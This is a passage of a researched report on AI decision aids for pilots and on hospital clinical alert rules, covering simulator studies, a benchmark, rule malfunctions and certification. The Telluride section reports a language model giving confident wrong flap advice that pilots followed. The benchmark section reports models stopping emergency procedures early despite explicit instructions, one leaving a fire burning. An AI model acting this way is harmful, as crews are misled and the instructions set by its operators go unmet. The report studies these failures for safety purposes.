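In January 2026 the team was still analysing the results and planned to publish them in a paper. No paper seems to have appeared by late October. The team had meanwhile built a version that can talk to pilots and process images.

Comparing each pilot's two flights removes differences between pilots, but if everyone flew without the assistant first, practice could explain part of any improvement. The paper should also report whether the assistant was wrong at any point and how the pilots responded. According to Beach, a member of the test team learned from the flights which information pilots trusted. If the researchers recorded this systematically, it could be more useful than an average workload score.

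### Wrong flap advice at Telluride

In *A Pilot Study*, presented in March 2025, Arnold, Robertson and colleagues from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and a private laboratory found a language model giving wrong advice. They had 23 volunteer pilots fly a simulated Beech G36, a single-engine light aircraft, out of Telluride in the Colorado mountains. The aircraft was at its maximum weight on a 39-degree day, when the thin air left it barely able to climb.

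One group could question Claude 3 Opus, a 2024 Anthropic model that newer ones have since replaced. It could retrieve passages from the aircraft's manuals, flying videos and airport data, and its instructions described the aircraft and the planned route. The other group had LISA, which read the simulator's instruments and gave short warnings without being asked. LISA used rules and machine learning to compare the flight with reports of past accidents and near-accidents.

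On the first flight, the engine reached only 2,500 revolutions a minute instead of at least 2,650, so the pilots should have abandoned the take-off. All 11 pilots with the language model took off and crashed, while 80 per cent of those with LISA avoided the accident. On the second flight, the engine was sound and pilots had two attempts to climb over the mountains. Everyone with LISA succeeded, compared with 36 per cent of the language-model group.

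Only two of the 11 pilots used the language model on the second flight. It gave wrong advice about the flaps, and both pilots crashed. The G36's handbook calls for flaps up in those conditions, but the model recommended extending them slightly, which works better for takeoff in most training aircraft and was what most pilots expected. Arnold and colleagues write that the false answer dispelled one pilot's doubts.

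They call it a hallucination, the usual term for a fluent but false statement from a language model. They do not explain whether the search failed to find the handbook page or the model did not use it. A better search would fix only the first fault. Showing the pilot the retrieved passages could have helped in either case. A pilot who saw the handbook page would have found the right setting, and one who saw only a general flying video would have had a reason to look further.

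The experiment is weaker evidence about language models than it appears from the crash counts. On the first flight, a pilot who had not noticed the low engine speed had no reason to ask about it, so LISA's main advantage may have been that it had live data and alerted pilots without being asked. LeRAAT also starts by itself, but only after a master warning or caution. The scenarios also suited LISA because they closely followed real accidents and its knowledge came from accident reports. None of the scenarios tested what pilots would do after a false warning.

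### An instruction to finish every step

*AeroCopilotBench* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve much newer models on emergencies in a simulated Cessna 172S and a twin-engine Piper Seminole. The 73 tasks included engine failures, fires and landing gear that would not extend. No pilots took part. Each model played the monitoring pilot, reading instruments and setting switches by sending commands to the simulation, while an imaginary captain flew.

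Each model attempted each task three times. A run counted as a success only if the model reached every goal of the handbook procedure and broke none of its safety rules. Putting a switch back later did not cancel a violation.

| Model | Successful runs | Tasks with three successes in three runs | Runs that broke no safety rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol (OpenAI) | 72.6% | 53.4% | 97.3% |
| gemini-3.5-flash (Google) | 59.4% | 42.5% | 99.5% |
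| qwen3.7-max (Alibaba) | 58.9% | 50.7% | 90.4% |
| GLM-5.1 (Z.AI) | 53.0% | 41.1% | 96.3% |
| deepseek-v4-pro (DeepSeek) | 46.1% | 28.8% | 96.8% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B (Alibaba) | 12.3% | 2.7% | 79.9% |

The other six models, from GLM-5.2 down to Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, succeeded in between 45.7 and 18.7 per cent of runs.

The safety condition hardly changes these scores. Of 1,604 failed runs, only 20 completed the procedure and failed because they broke a safety rule. Counting those 20 as successes would raise the overall success rate from 39.0 to 39.7 per cent. The models broke a rule in 296 runs, but 276 of those would have failed anyway because the procedure was incomplete. An aircraft can still be in danger after a run without violations, since a model that does nothing about a fire may break no listed rule.

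In two-thirds of the failures, the model achieved the critical goals but left other steps undone. Yuan and colleagues had instructed every model in writing to stop only after completing "every applicable step of the procedure", and had warned that normal instrument readings did not prove the procedure was complete. Despite these clear instructions, the models stopped early in more than a thousand runs.

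Missing knowledge can't fully explain the omissions, even though the test gave the models no handbook text or checklist search. The models often left out steps that they carried out in another run of the same task. This was true of 88 per cent of the 25 omissions recorded for GPT-5.6-sol, and of 44 to 89 per cent for the other models. The instruction may still have helped, since the experiment had no version without it for comparison.

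Handling an electrical fire in the Cessna was the hardest common task. Nine of the twelve models never succeeded, and GPT-5.6-sol succeeded in 47 per cent of its runs. In one run, deepseek-v4-pro left the standby battery on, so the fire kept burning. It read the fire warning five times, reasoned that the light "might just stay lit until we reset things", then opened the cabin vents and restored the power. The warning was still on when the run ended.

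That error came with a reason a pilot could have challenged, but most errors did not. Yuan and colleagues examined 1,580 unmet goals and broken rules in the failed runs of qwen3.7-max, deepseek-v4-pro, Kimi-K2.6 and Qwen3.5-122B-A10B. The models' text included a reason for about 37 per cent of them.

Some of the reasons were also plausible but wrong. Three of these four models closed the cooling flap on a burning engine to starve the fire of air, although the Piper's handbook calls for it to be open. As with the flaps at Telluride, the models applied general knowledge instead of the rule for the particular aircraft, and a pilot with the same knowledge might have agreed. Better models still made such errors. On the 20 tasks from the four scenarios where these errors were common, GPT-5.6-sol succeeded in 40 per cent of runs, against 80 per cent on a comparison set. Retrieving the right handbook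 page should help most with these errors, but the benchmark did not test that.

Two models with the same average success rate can also pose different problems for a crew. Gemini-3.5-flash and qwen3.7-max each succeeded in about 59 per cent of runs, but qwen3.7-max's failures were more consistent. When it missed a goal or broke a rule, it did so again in another run of the same task 88 per cent of the time, compared with 56 per cent for gemini-3.5-flash. An airline could list the procedures that qwen3.7-max handles badly and tell crews not to use it for them, but gemini-3.5-flash's mistakes would be harder to plan for because they are less consistent.

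### Why one sentence can change an unrelated answer

In the Munich aid, changing the crosswind limit altered only the crosswind part of each airport's score. Anyone with the formula could work out beforehand which recommendations would change. A language model, however, calculates each piece of its answer from all the text before it, including every instruction, so an instruction about one topic can also affect what the model says about others.

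An instruction meant to change only the style of an assistant's answers could also change the procedures they give. In an invented example, an airline adds "Keep every answer under forty words" because pilots find the assistant long-winded. Its advice on a fuel leak becomes quicker to read, but its advice on an electrical fire might no longer tell the pilot to leave the vents closed until the fire is out. No cockpit study seems to have measured how often such side effects occur.

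The assistant's earlier answers are also part of the text it reads, so one mistake can lead to another. *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models* (2026) describes a way to separate initial mistakes from the ones they cause. The researchers gave a model acting as a controller the pilot's side of 36 radio exchanges from a flight around San Francisco Bay, once with the model's own replies left in the history and once with the real controller's replies in their place. An airline could use the same method to find out whether an edit made individual answers worse or made the assistant worse at recovering from its own errors.

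### What pilots can use in late 2026

The clearest example on sale is ClearNOTAMs, which turns coded notices about closures and hazards into plain-language summaries. The flight-planning company Jeppesen ForeFlight launched it in July 2026, according to AVweb. The original notices remain available, so a pilot can check a summary against its source. But if a summary leaves out a closed runway, nothing in it prompts the pilot to open the original.

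Other products are still in testing or development:

- Beacon AI's assistant, Murdock, made five flights on three US Air Force KC-46A tankers in August and September 2026, as reported in News' *US Air Force tests AI-powered pilot assistant aboard military aircraft* (2026). It takes data from the aircraft and informs the crew but cannot control anything. The report does not mention a language model.
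- SyberJet announced an assistant called SyberPilot in October. Ryan (2026), in *SyberJet Unveils AI-Assisted Cockpit System*, reports that the company plans to start flight tests of the avionics in 2027 and deliver its first new jets in 2032.
- Embry-Riddle, an aeronautical university, is developing a tool that transcribes controllers' radio calls and picks out the important information. Eclipse Aerospace, an aircraft company, is paying for the work and supporting it with flight-test facilities.

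*AI Comes to the Cockpit* (Siff, 2026) counted more than a dozen companies working on AI products for cockpits, but the count includes camera systems that look for other aircraft and Merlin's automated pilot. Research prototypes go further. One, described in *AdaptiveCoPilot* (2025), adapts a language model's guidance to the pilot's mental state. Mykel Kochenderfer, who leads a Stanford laboratory, told CNN in *AI is learning to fly airplanes* that such assistance was promising but that the industry had "a long way to go" in hardening it and earning trust.

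None of these reports gives evidence that a product improves pilots' decisions. Murdock's 20 flight hours suggest only that the equipment can work aboard an operational tanker.

### Easy to change, hard to check

Plain language works best for facts about a single flight. An operator could enter in one sentence that a trauma centre was full, which NASA's sliders did not allow, and see at once whether the next answer took it into account. A mistake by the operator would affect only that flight, and somebody would be watching it.

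A standing instruction is riskier because it affects every crew in every emergency, including many that nobody at the airline has tested. The obvious safeguard is to run a set of test emergencies before and after each edit, repeating each test because the answers vary from run to run. If an edit lowered the rate of correctly completed procedures from 73 to 63 per cent, the airline would need about 340 independent runs of each version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the drop at the usual level of significance. That is nearly five runs of each task in a set as large as AeroCopilotBench.

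A computer can do that overnight. Rare errors are the expensive ones. To be 95 per cent confident that a dangerous answer occurs less than once in 1,000 runs, the airline would need about 3,000 runs without a single one, and someone or something would have to judge every answer correctly. The result would also hold only for situations like those in the test. When the supplier updates the model, the work starts again. (Certifying machine learning for aircraft raises further difficulties.)

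Supporters can fairly reply that without an assistant, a pilot has a long manual and no time to search it. The G36 handbook has 419 pages, and even pilots with unlimited time to plan missed the flap setting. An assistant that finds and displays the right page would be worth having even if its own summary were sometimes wrong. It would be closer to a search engine than an adviser, which is roughly how Beach describes the Stanford tool.

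Airlines can also rely less on the instructions. A limit such as the shortest usable runway belongs in ordinary code, because the model may not always follow an instruction to reject short runways. The document store is a better place for most other changes. If the assistant gives the wrong flap setting, the airline could remove the videos about other aircraft and make sure the search returns the handbook page. A training captain can check this fix by reading the page. Adding "always follow the handbook" to the instructions would be quicker, but nobody could tell from reading the instruction whether it had worked.

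## Clinical alert rules that hospitals write and change themselves

Ordinary rules are easier to check than a language model's written instructions, and hospitals have long written and changed their own. Their electronic patient record systems include clinical decision support, software that shows alerts, for example when a doctor prescribes a drug the patient is allergic to. Some alert rules come with the record system, and hospital staff write others.

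### What a rule contains

An alert rule has four parts. The trigger is the event that makes the computer check the rule, such as a doctor opening a patient's chart. The data are the facts the rule takes from the record, the logic is the test it applies to them, and the action is usually a message.

Arden Syntax is a standard language for writing clinical alert rules, maintained by the health-data standards body HL7. Each rule is a separate text called a Medical Logic Module, which HL7 defines as holding enough knowledge to make a single decision. According to *Knowledge-Based Query Construction Using the CDSS Knowledge Base for Efficient Evidence Retrieval*, a module contains the parts that carry out the rule, maintenance entries such as its title and author, and library entries such as its purpose and supporting literature.

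The module below is a simplified version of a rule from Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. Amiodarone, a drug for irregular heartbeat, can disturb the thyroid gland, so the hospital wanted patients who take it to have a yearly blood test for thyroid-stimulating hormone (TSH).

```
maintenance:
  title:   Thyroid test for patients on amiodarone
  author:  (name of the responsible clinician)
library:
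  purpose: Detect thyroid problems caused by the drug
knowledge:
  evoke:   a user opens the patient's chart
  data:    drug_start := read first {medications, code 40}
           last_test  := read last {lab results, code TSH}
  logic:   if drug_start is more than 1 year ago
           and no last_test is within the past 1 year
           then conclude true
  action:  write "On amiodarone for over a year.
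                  Consider ordering a TSH test."
```

The designers of Arden Syntax wanted clinicians to be able to write and check rules like this, but hospitals mostly had programmers and other specialists turn the clinicians' knowledge into modules. A doctor can still read the logic above and object that a year is too long.

The text in curly braces is harder to check because it specifies where this particular hospital keeps its data. Another hospital might store amiodarone under a different number. Jenders, Sujansky and colleagues (1997), in *Towards improved knowledge sharing*, explain that Arden Syntax sets no standard for these queries because clinical databases differ in structure and vocabulary. A hospital that adopts the rule therefore has to rewrite its queries. Specialists call this the curly braces problem. The problem persisted in 2022, according to *AMIA 2022 Annual Symposium,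 Washington, D.C*, an account by the software company Medexter of a proposal to base the queries on a common data model.

### Four malfunctions in Boston

The thyroid rule stopped working for new patients although nobody had edited it. In *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*, Wright, Hickman and colleagues (2016) traced the fault to November 2009, when the record system's internal code for amiodarone changed from 40 to 7099 but the rule still checked for 40.

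Patients already taking amiodarone kept the old code, so their alerts still appeared. The rule applied to new patients only after they had taken the drug for a year, so no alerts were missing during the first year. After that, the number of alerts fell slowly as patients with the old code stopped taking the drug and others started. Wright discovered the fault by chance in February 2013, when he demonstrated the system and the alert did not appear for his test patients. The hospital fixed it the next day.

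The team then plotted how often each of the 201 active alerts had fired per day and looked for odd patterns. They investigated four malfunctions in all:

| Alert | What had changed | Estimated effect | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thyroid test | The drug's code, elsewhere in the record system | 9,774 missing alerts | Over three years |
| Lead test for two-year-olds | The rule itself, apparently by mistake | 176,708 missing alerts | 850 days |
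| All reminders | Program code, tidied during a software upgrade | 859,182 surplus alerts | A few days |
| Drugs against blood clots | A separate drug classification service, which failed after a restart | 69,592 surplus alerts | 19 days |

The researchers estimated the effects by fitting a trend to each alert's normal periods, allowing for quieter weekends, and comparing the expected count with the actual one. The same alert can fire many times for one patient, so the number of patients affected was much smaller than these numbers.

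Massachusetts law requires regular lead testing of children. The lead alert failed because somebody had added two conditions, one on the child's sex and one on smoking status, without specifying which values should match. The computer treated such conditions as false, so the rule could never fire. The staff's manual change log had no entry for this rule since 2006, and nobody had recorded the later removal of the two conditions either. A software fault made it impossible to reconstruct the order of the edits from the system's automatic log, so the investigators compared versions of the rule on old backup tapes.

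Users reported the surplus alerts almost at once because some were obviously wrong. After the upgrade, for example, the system recommended mammograms and Pap smears for a healthy two-month-old boy. A busy doctor is less likely to notice when an alert fails to appear.

Reading the thyroid rule would not have exposed its fault, because the code 40 looks as plausible as 7099. As with the letter R near Cali, the error was in what the identifier referred to. So an organisation that can read its rules also needs to know which codes and outside services they depend on.

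### How common such faults are

Wright and colleagues also surveyed chief medical information officers, the doctors responsible for a hospital's clinical software. Of the 29 who replied, 27 had experienced at least one malfunction, and about two-thirds had them at least once a year. Eighteen had seen malfunctions that software upgrades contributed to, and the same number had seen ones that changes to codes or data fields contributed to. Twenty-four had learned of malfunctions from users' reports, but only six had found any by reviewing reports of how the alerts performed. None was totally confident of catching every malfunction before it reached users, and 18 had little or no confidence.

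The respondents came from a professional mailing list, and people with a malfunction to report may have been more likely to answer. The survey shows that hospitals other than the Boston one had the problem, but not how many. *Clinical decisions support malfunctions in a commercial electronic health record* (Kassakian, Yackel and colleagues, 2017) reports such faults in a commercial system, whereas the Boston hospital had built its own.

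Wright, Ai and colleagues later analysed a larger collection of 68 cases from 14 American sites in *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions* (2018). The most common causes were mistakes in building a correctly designed rule (14 cases), mistakes in the design (11), new codes that nobody added to the rule (10) and defects in the record software (10). More than half of the rules had been wrong since their release. Users found 37 of the faults, and reviews of how often alerts fired found 17.

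Testing found only five, but that count understates the value of testing, because the researchers generally left out faults that hospitals had caught before release. Silent failures are probably undercounted too, because users mostly report what they see. They made up 18 of the 68 cases, compared with 33 in which an alert appeared when it should not have.

### Revising alerts that clinicians override

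Even an alert that works as designed may be useless. *Clinician collaboration to improve clinical decision support* (McCoy, Russo and colleagues, 2022) cites studies in which clinicians overrode between 49 and 96 per cent of alerts. Too many irrelevant alerts can cause alert fatigue, in which people stop paying attention to the important ones as well. But an override can also be the right decision, and it is underreliance only if the alert was right. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity*, a review, points out that the clinician may know of an exception or have seen the same message already.

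At Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee, clinicians acted on 8 per cent of alerts in 2020, and the hospital wanted to raise that to 30 per cent. One alert prompted anaesthetists to discuss weight loss with patients who were unconscious on the operating table, according to the hospital's *Clickbusters program takes on EHR alert fatigue* (2020). Another recommended a programme that no longer existed.

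The hospital already had about 70 doctors, nurses, pharmacists and other staff with training and certification in building content for the record system. It asked them to review existing alerts in two rounds of three months. To help them choose, McCoy and colleagues gave each group of alerts a burden score:

burden = total firings + 10 × overrides of interrupting alerts

The influenza vaccination alerts, with 39,740 firings and 6,681 such overrides, scored 106,550. An alert for bronchiolitis in children scored 4,398.

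Reviewers first studied the alert's logic, how often people accepted it and why colleagues had built it. They read the comments of users who had overridden it, checked the medical evidence and discussed possible changes with the affected departments. Then they edited a development copy, tested it, released it and watched the results. They could also recommend switching the alert off.

Before the programme, the hospital's 419 alerts fired 488,425 times a week, and 42,982 of these firings interrupted the user. After six months and reviews of 84 alerts, the weekly total had fallen by more than 70,000, or about 15 per cent. This was a large reduction, but it could not have brought the hospital near its goal, because even if nobody had acted on any of the removed alerts, removing them would have raised the acceptance rate only from 8 to about 9.5 per cent.

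A drop in the number of alerts can also mean either that the rules have improved or that one has stopped working. When the lead alert in Boston broke, the number of alerts fell by about 208 a day. So a hospital also needs to check that the tests and treatments an alert is meant to prompt still happen.

Results elsewhere vary. The review *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* mentions a centre where staff received an average of 48 alerts per admission, and a later check found 92 per cent of them clinically insignificant. A redesign cut the volume by 75 per cent, and acceptance improved. *A Closer Look at the “Right” Format for Clinical Decision Support* evaluated a redesigned alert whose weekly firings rose from 12,872 to 42,527. Users clicked its link 0.67 times per patient both before and after the redesign.

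### Language models that draft rules

Clinicians have little time to write rules, so Sivasothy, Bingham and colleagues (2026) tried having language models write a first draft in *Large language models and conditional rules in clinical decision support systems*. Two hospitals had used 41 rules to label COVID-19 patients as high, medium or low risk, or as "uncertain" when data were incomplete. The researchers told eight models which variables these rules used and asked each for an equivalent set. They then applied each set to 3,277 assessments of 109 patients and counted how often it agreed with the hospitals' rules.

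Average agreement ranged from 32 to 71 per cent for five conventional models, depending on the model and the prompt. For three reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer, it ranged from 36 to 82 per cent. The models often failed to label incomplete data as uncertain. Results also varied greatly between repetitions. With one type of prompt, Claude 4 Sonnet's ten attempts ranged from 2 to 85 per cent. The newest models in the study date from 2025, and their successors may do better.

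This inconsistency matters less here than in a cockpit assistant that composes a new answer each time. Once a hospital has chosen a draft, the rules behave the same way on every run, and clinicians can read them and test them on old cases. Sivasothy and colleagues think such drafts could save clinicians time, but they did not measure whether they do. Checking 41 plausible rules for a missing exception might take nearly as long as writing them.

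*Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety* tested a language model as an alternative to alert rules. On 91 prescribing errors, a pharmacist working with the model reached 61 per cent accuracy, better than either alone. For errors that could cause serious harm, the pair was 1.5 times as accurate as a pharmacist alone. The gain is substantial, but a hospital that replaced its rules with a model could no longer read and correct them one by one.

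### What an airline could copy

If an airline adds a rule that corrects the fuel prediction when the landing gear is down, the computer should automatically record that edit and every later one, with the date, the author and the previous version. The log in Boston was kept by hand, and it failed when people forgot to update it. With an automatic record, investigators could tell which version an aircraft carried on a given flight.

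After any change, the airline should also run regression tests, which check that what worked before still works. Boston had no such tests for rules that nobody intended to edit. Wright and colleagues recommend that someone other than the rule's author do the testing, and that hospitals test in the live system too. Several sites in the later collection had to rebuild rules by hand when moving them from the test system to the live one, and the copies often differed.

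Monitoring how often a rule fires can reveal a silent failure. At one hospital, an outside service that checked orders for scans stopped returning results for four days. Nobody complained, but automatic monitoring raised an alarm when the alerts fell from over 1,000 a day to none. The slow decline of the thyroid alert would have been harder to catch.

An airline could not rely on this method for emergencies. If a working gear-down rule fires twice a year across the fleet on average, it will not fire at all in about one year in seven (by the Poisson formula, e⁻² = 0.135). The airline would have to trigger the rule on purpose, in a simulator or by replaying recorded flights.

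Each rule needs a named owner and a deputy. At one hospital, the influenza vaccination alert had to be switched on by hand every season, and in two separate years it stayed off because the person responsible was on leave.

The hospital evidence is about changes that staff make at a desk over days or weeks, so it supports letting airlines edit rules between flights much more than letting pilots edit them during an emergency. Hospitals can also release a revised rule themselves, whereas an airline may first need the aviation authority's approval.

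A fleet of identical aircraft avoids the curly braces problem, because a rule that can read its data on one aircraft can read them on the others. Real fleets are less uniform; the Boeing at Cali, for example, lacked optional software. In a uniform fleet, a bad rule also reaches every aircraft with the next update. McCoy and colleagues suggest trying a change on a small group of users first. An airline could do the same with a few aircraft, but a rule for a rare fault might never fire during the trial.

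## Certification: who may change a cockpit aid, and how

The Boston hospital repaired its thyroid alert the day after Wright noticed the fault. An airline could not do that with an aid built into its aircraft, because an aviation authority has approved one particular version of the software. The FAA's *Software Approval Guidelines* (2018) list what the approved design contains, including the requirements, the source code, the executable program and an index that identifies the exact version. Before an official flight test, inspectors confirm that the aircraft carries that version.

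Approval covers one version of a program because the supporting evidence applies only to that version. To produce this evidence, manufacturers usually follow DO-178C, a 2011 standard from the industry body RTCA that sets objectives for planning, writing, testing and controlling airborne software. The number of objectives increases with the harm a fault could do, from level E, for software whose faults have no effect on safety, to level A, for software whose faults could bring down the aircraft. An edited program lacks the evidence needed for approval, even if the edit is an improvement.

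Pilots reprogram the flight management system every day. They can because the manufacturer tested it as a program that accepts new routes, so a new route is an input to the approved version. Users can change other aids in the same way if the authority approves a range of changes beforehand. The manufacturer then has to show that nothing a user does within that range makes the aircraft unsafe.

### Software that the airline may change

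DO-178C provides for user-modifiable software, which the operator may change without a new review by the authority. The manufacturer splits the program into a part the operator can edit and a protected part that no edit may interfere with. *DO-248C*, the standard's companion volume of questions and answers, explains that the editing method the manufacturer supplies must be the only way to make a change.

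In an aid like Playbook, the plays could be editable while the planner and its link to the autopilot stay protected. If an airline writes a play with an impossible altitude, the planner has to reject it and keep working.

An FAA order on software approval, first issued in 2003 and cancelled in 2018, set out the duties of manufacturers and airlines. The manufacturer had to build the safeguards around the protected part of the software to the standard required for the system's most severe possible failure. Those safeguards could not depend on anything the user did, and they had to withstand deliberate tampering as well as accidents. The airline could make changes within the manufacturer's constraints, but it became responsible for version control, quality assurance and verification. An airline that altered the protected part put the aircraft's type certificate at risk.

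The order also required that users' changes not affect safety margins, aircraft capabilities or crew workload. Taken literally, this rules out most useful edits to a decision aid, since reducing workload is one of its main purposes. A more workable reading is that edits may not make workload or safety worse than the authority has already accepted, but the order was not worded that way.

A fuel correction for the A310 would have faced another restriction. Under the order, any change to data that crews use to work out aircraft performance needed the authority's approval, even if the display presented the data as advisory. An airline therefore could not have added its own gear-down rule as a user modification. But if the manufacturer had provided an approved field for a fuel factor, a pilot could have entered the correction there in flight.

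The FAA was also wary of several adjustable values in combination, because testing each one through its range does not show that every combination is acceptable. Weights in a ranking have the same problem. Six sliders with eleven positions each have about 1.77 million combinations, and a tester would have to try them with many emergencies and sets of airports. The FAA generally accepted only sets of values that somebody had verified together. For a diversion aid, these could be presets for situations such as a sick passenger or bad weather.

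A designer who wants to let crews adjust the sliders freely can put hard limits, such as the shortest usable runway, in the protected part, where no combination of weights can override them. Poorly chosen weights can still lead the aid to recommend a dangerous option among the remaining airports, such as a distant one with good passenger services when the aircraft is on fire.

The FAA's current circular, FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), has much less on the subject. Developers should supply the information needed for the safety assessment of the whole system, and should develop the modifiable part to at least the software level assigned to it. The passage does not repeat the older restrictions on performance data and combined values, so they are evidence of how the FAA reasoned, not of what it requires today. Europe's version,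 EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*, matches the American circular as far as practicable. (EASA is the European Union Aviation Safety Agency.)

### Configuration data

A manufacturer can also change what the software does without changing the executable program, by putting values in a separate file. DO-178C calls such a file a parameter data item. It could hold the preset weights for a diversion aid, or the landing distances for one aircraft type. According to *FTP1000 Parameter Data Items Clarifications* (2020), authorities review some aspects of these data when they certify the software, and checks during manufacturing cover others.

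The file needs its own verification. In a short paper on such data, RTCA (2022) responds to questions from industry about how two of the relevant objectives differ between aircraft and ground systems, so the subject is evidently not simple even for specialists.

Changing a value can be much easier than changing the program if somebody has already tested the alternatives. Under the 2003 order, a change to an older system might count as minor if, for example, the new setting fell within a band already tested and approved, or the new option came from a set already verified. Even when the data are separate from the program, the airline may edit them only if the manufacturer has made the file user-modifiable. Otherwise, the airline has to ask for a new file.

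Loading a new file requires further safeguards. Under the current circular, software loaded in the field needs protection against corruption and partial loading, a part number that can be checked on board, and a mechanism that prevents the loading function from starting by accident in flight. An airline that distributed plays as loadable files would therefore install them on the ground, much as it does new editions of the navigation database.

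### Tablet applications

Many of the aids in the experiments, including those from Munich and Stanford, ran on tablets, and the rules for tablets are lighter. An electronic flight bag is a portable or installed device with the charts, manuals and calculators that pilots used to carry on paper. American and European authorities generally review how an airline uses its applications and do not certify each one as part of the aircraft's design. The airline can therefore update an application without a new aircraft approval, though it still has to test the update and train its crews.

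In exchange, the rules limit the harm an application can do. A malfunction should have no more than a minor effect on safety, and the application may not replace equipment the aircraft has to carry.

It is debatable whether a diversion aid stays below that limit. Wrong advice about bad weather at the destination may waste only time and fuel if the crew has plenty of both. The same error could be fatal in an aircraft that is running out of fuel, as the A310 was. The developer could restrict the aid to situations where a mistake is tolerable, but crews most want help in situations where it is not. Labelling the output as advice does not solve the problem if a busy pilot has no practical way to check it.

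### Europe's approach to AI

EASA divides aviation AI into four levels by its relationship with the human user. The descriptions in the table come from EASA (2026), a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities. I assigned the examples to the levels.

| Level | What the AI does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information, with no direct user interaction and no link to decisions | A background program that sorts maintenance data |
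| 1 | Helps a person gather information, analyse it or decide | A trained model that ranks airports |
| 2 | Decides or acts automatically under human oversight, in cooperation or collaboration with people | A planner that starts a diversion while the pilot can step in |
| 3 | Operates with little or no human intervention in real time | An aircraft that chooses an airport and lands there by itself |

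An aid can therefore move up a level when its authority changes, even if its ranking model stays the same. Playbook makes a similar distinction between a plan that waits for approval and one that the software carries out unless somebody stops it.

EASA wants users to have enough information to understand a system's function, limits, assumptions and outputs. The amount of explanation should fit the safety and operational context. This suits the Munich pilots, who asked more often what the aid's figures covered than why it recommended an airport.

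EASA also recognises that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough. It proposes that authorities ask whether the person's role is realistic in abnormal operations and what the system should not be used for. Both questions would have been useful for assessing the A310's fuel prediction.

For trained models, EASA wants evidence about the data and the learning process as well as the finished program, because it considers a model's behaviour inseparable from its data and training. It also wants version control and in-service monitoring for problems such as data drift, when operating conditions no longer resemble the training data. Manufacturers can still retrain a model, but the retrained model needs evidence too.

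A model that keeps learning in service is harder to certify because there is no fixed version to approve. EASA's first proposed rules exclude such models and systems whose failure could be catastrophic, according to 120magl's blog post *Christmas Challenge*. A blog is a weak source for the scope of a regulation, but the exclusion of learning models fits EASA's emphasis on controlled versions. That exclusion would rule out an aid that quietly adjusted its ranking to each pilot's past choices.

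The rules are not finished. EASA drafted them in response to the European Union's AI Act, which sets requirements for high-risk AI, and published the proposal on 10 November 2025. It contains general standards for AI assurance, human factors and ethics at levels 1 and 2. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reports that public comments closed in March and that EASA had not published its responses as of 10 September. A second proposal is meant to apply the general standards to particular areas of aviation.

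EASA's first proposal covers supervised and unsupervised learning and leaves generative AI for later, according to *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation*, the agency's announcement as reprinted by Avionics and Testing Innovations. So language-model assistants would have to wait. In June, EASA (2026) separately opened a draft of its technical guidance for comment until 12 August. The draft adds level 3, as well as reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and symbolic AI (reasoning with explicit rules or facts).

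FOR-DEC AI, a cockpit aid from the company Kairós Aeroespacial, helps crews organise information and compare options. The company says crews will be able to trace the aid's reasoning. It was a finalist in a competition at EASA's September conference, but reaching the final does not certify it.

### The American position

In its software circular, the FAA recognises supplements to DO-178C for model-based development, object-oriented programming and formal methods, which use mathematical proof. It recognises none for machine learning. The circular describes only one acceptable way to show compliance, so a manufacturer can propose another. If it does, FAA staff may need additional policy and guidance for each project, according to the agency's 2018 guidelines.

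A manufacturer with a trained model can therefore apply, but cannot know in advance exactly what evidence the FAA will accept. This uncertainty is a burden, particularly for a small company. In a 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance, the FAA distinguished systems that finish learning before they enter service from those that continue learning afterward, a distinction close to the European approach.

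### A copilot written in rules

Explicit rules allow a more thorough check of changes than tests alone. In *Assuring Increasingly Autonomous Systems in Human-Machine Teams* (2021), Bhattacharyya, Davis and colleagues used Soar, a system for writing programs as if-then rules, to build a software copilot for air taxis. In one scenario, satellite positioning disagrees with two other sensors, and the copilot asks the pilot whether to stop using the satellite data. In another, a damaged vehicle blocks the landing pad, so the pilot abandons the landing and the copilot proposes other sites. The pilot makes the final decision in both scenarios.

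One of its rules looks like this in plain language:

```
if    the current state is "takeoff"
and   the flight mode is "vertical"
and   the throttle is below 0.9
then  propose the operator "takeoff"
```

The researchers wrote a program that translates such rules for nuXmv, a model checker. A test runs software on selected cases, whereas a model checker searches the possible sequences of events in a model for one that breaks a requirement. If it finds one, it returns the sequence as a counterexample. One of the requirements had this form:

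G(*p* → F *q*)

Here *p* means the satellite position error is over its limit, and *q* means the copilot has marked the sensor as unreliable. G means "always" and F means "eventually", so whenever the error is over its limit, the copilot must eventually mark the sensor as unreliable.

The team ran 24 such queries for the sensor scenario and 26 for the abandoned landing. It also modelled the pilot and copilot together and proved properties of the pair, such as that the sensor in use does not change if the pilot disagrees with the copilot. The whole process exposed nine errors: five in the copilot's design, two in the translation and two in the requirements. In one design error, two conditions covered throttle settings below and above 0.9 but not 0.9 itself, so the throttle exceeded its maximum of 1.0.

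These proofs can miss errors, which matters to anyone who edits a rule. At one point, a wrongly declared variable made requirements pass that should have failed. The copilot also recommended a replacement sensor without checking that it was reliable, although the specification required this. The query for that part of the specification tested only whether a sensor was faulty and the pilot had agreed, so it could not have caught the omission. The researchers found it when they compared the specification with the copilot's rules.

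The translated rules also left out route calculation and the search for nearby airports, which are among the hardest tasks. A separate Java program did both, so the proofs do not show that the proposed landing site is a good one. The study did not cover pilots who respond late or not at all.

Bhattacharyya and colleagues did not study edits to the rules, but their method suggests what an edit would require. Suppose an airline lowers the limit in the rule above to 0.85 and forgets the matching rule for higher settings. The copilot then has no rule for settings between 0.85 and 0.9. Tests at 0.8 and 0.95 would miss the gap. To find it, the airline or manufacturer would have to:

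1. Translate the complete set of rules again, because a change to one can alter when another applies.
2. Rerun all 50 queries and examine any counterexample.
3. Write new queries for what the edit is supposed to achieve, since the old ones may not cover it.
4. Fly the affected scenarios in a simulator, in case the model of the aircraft is wrong.
5. Record the new version with its results.

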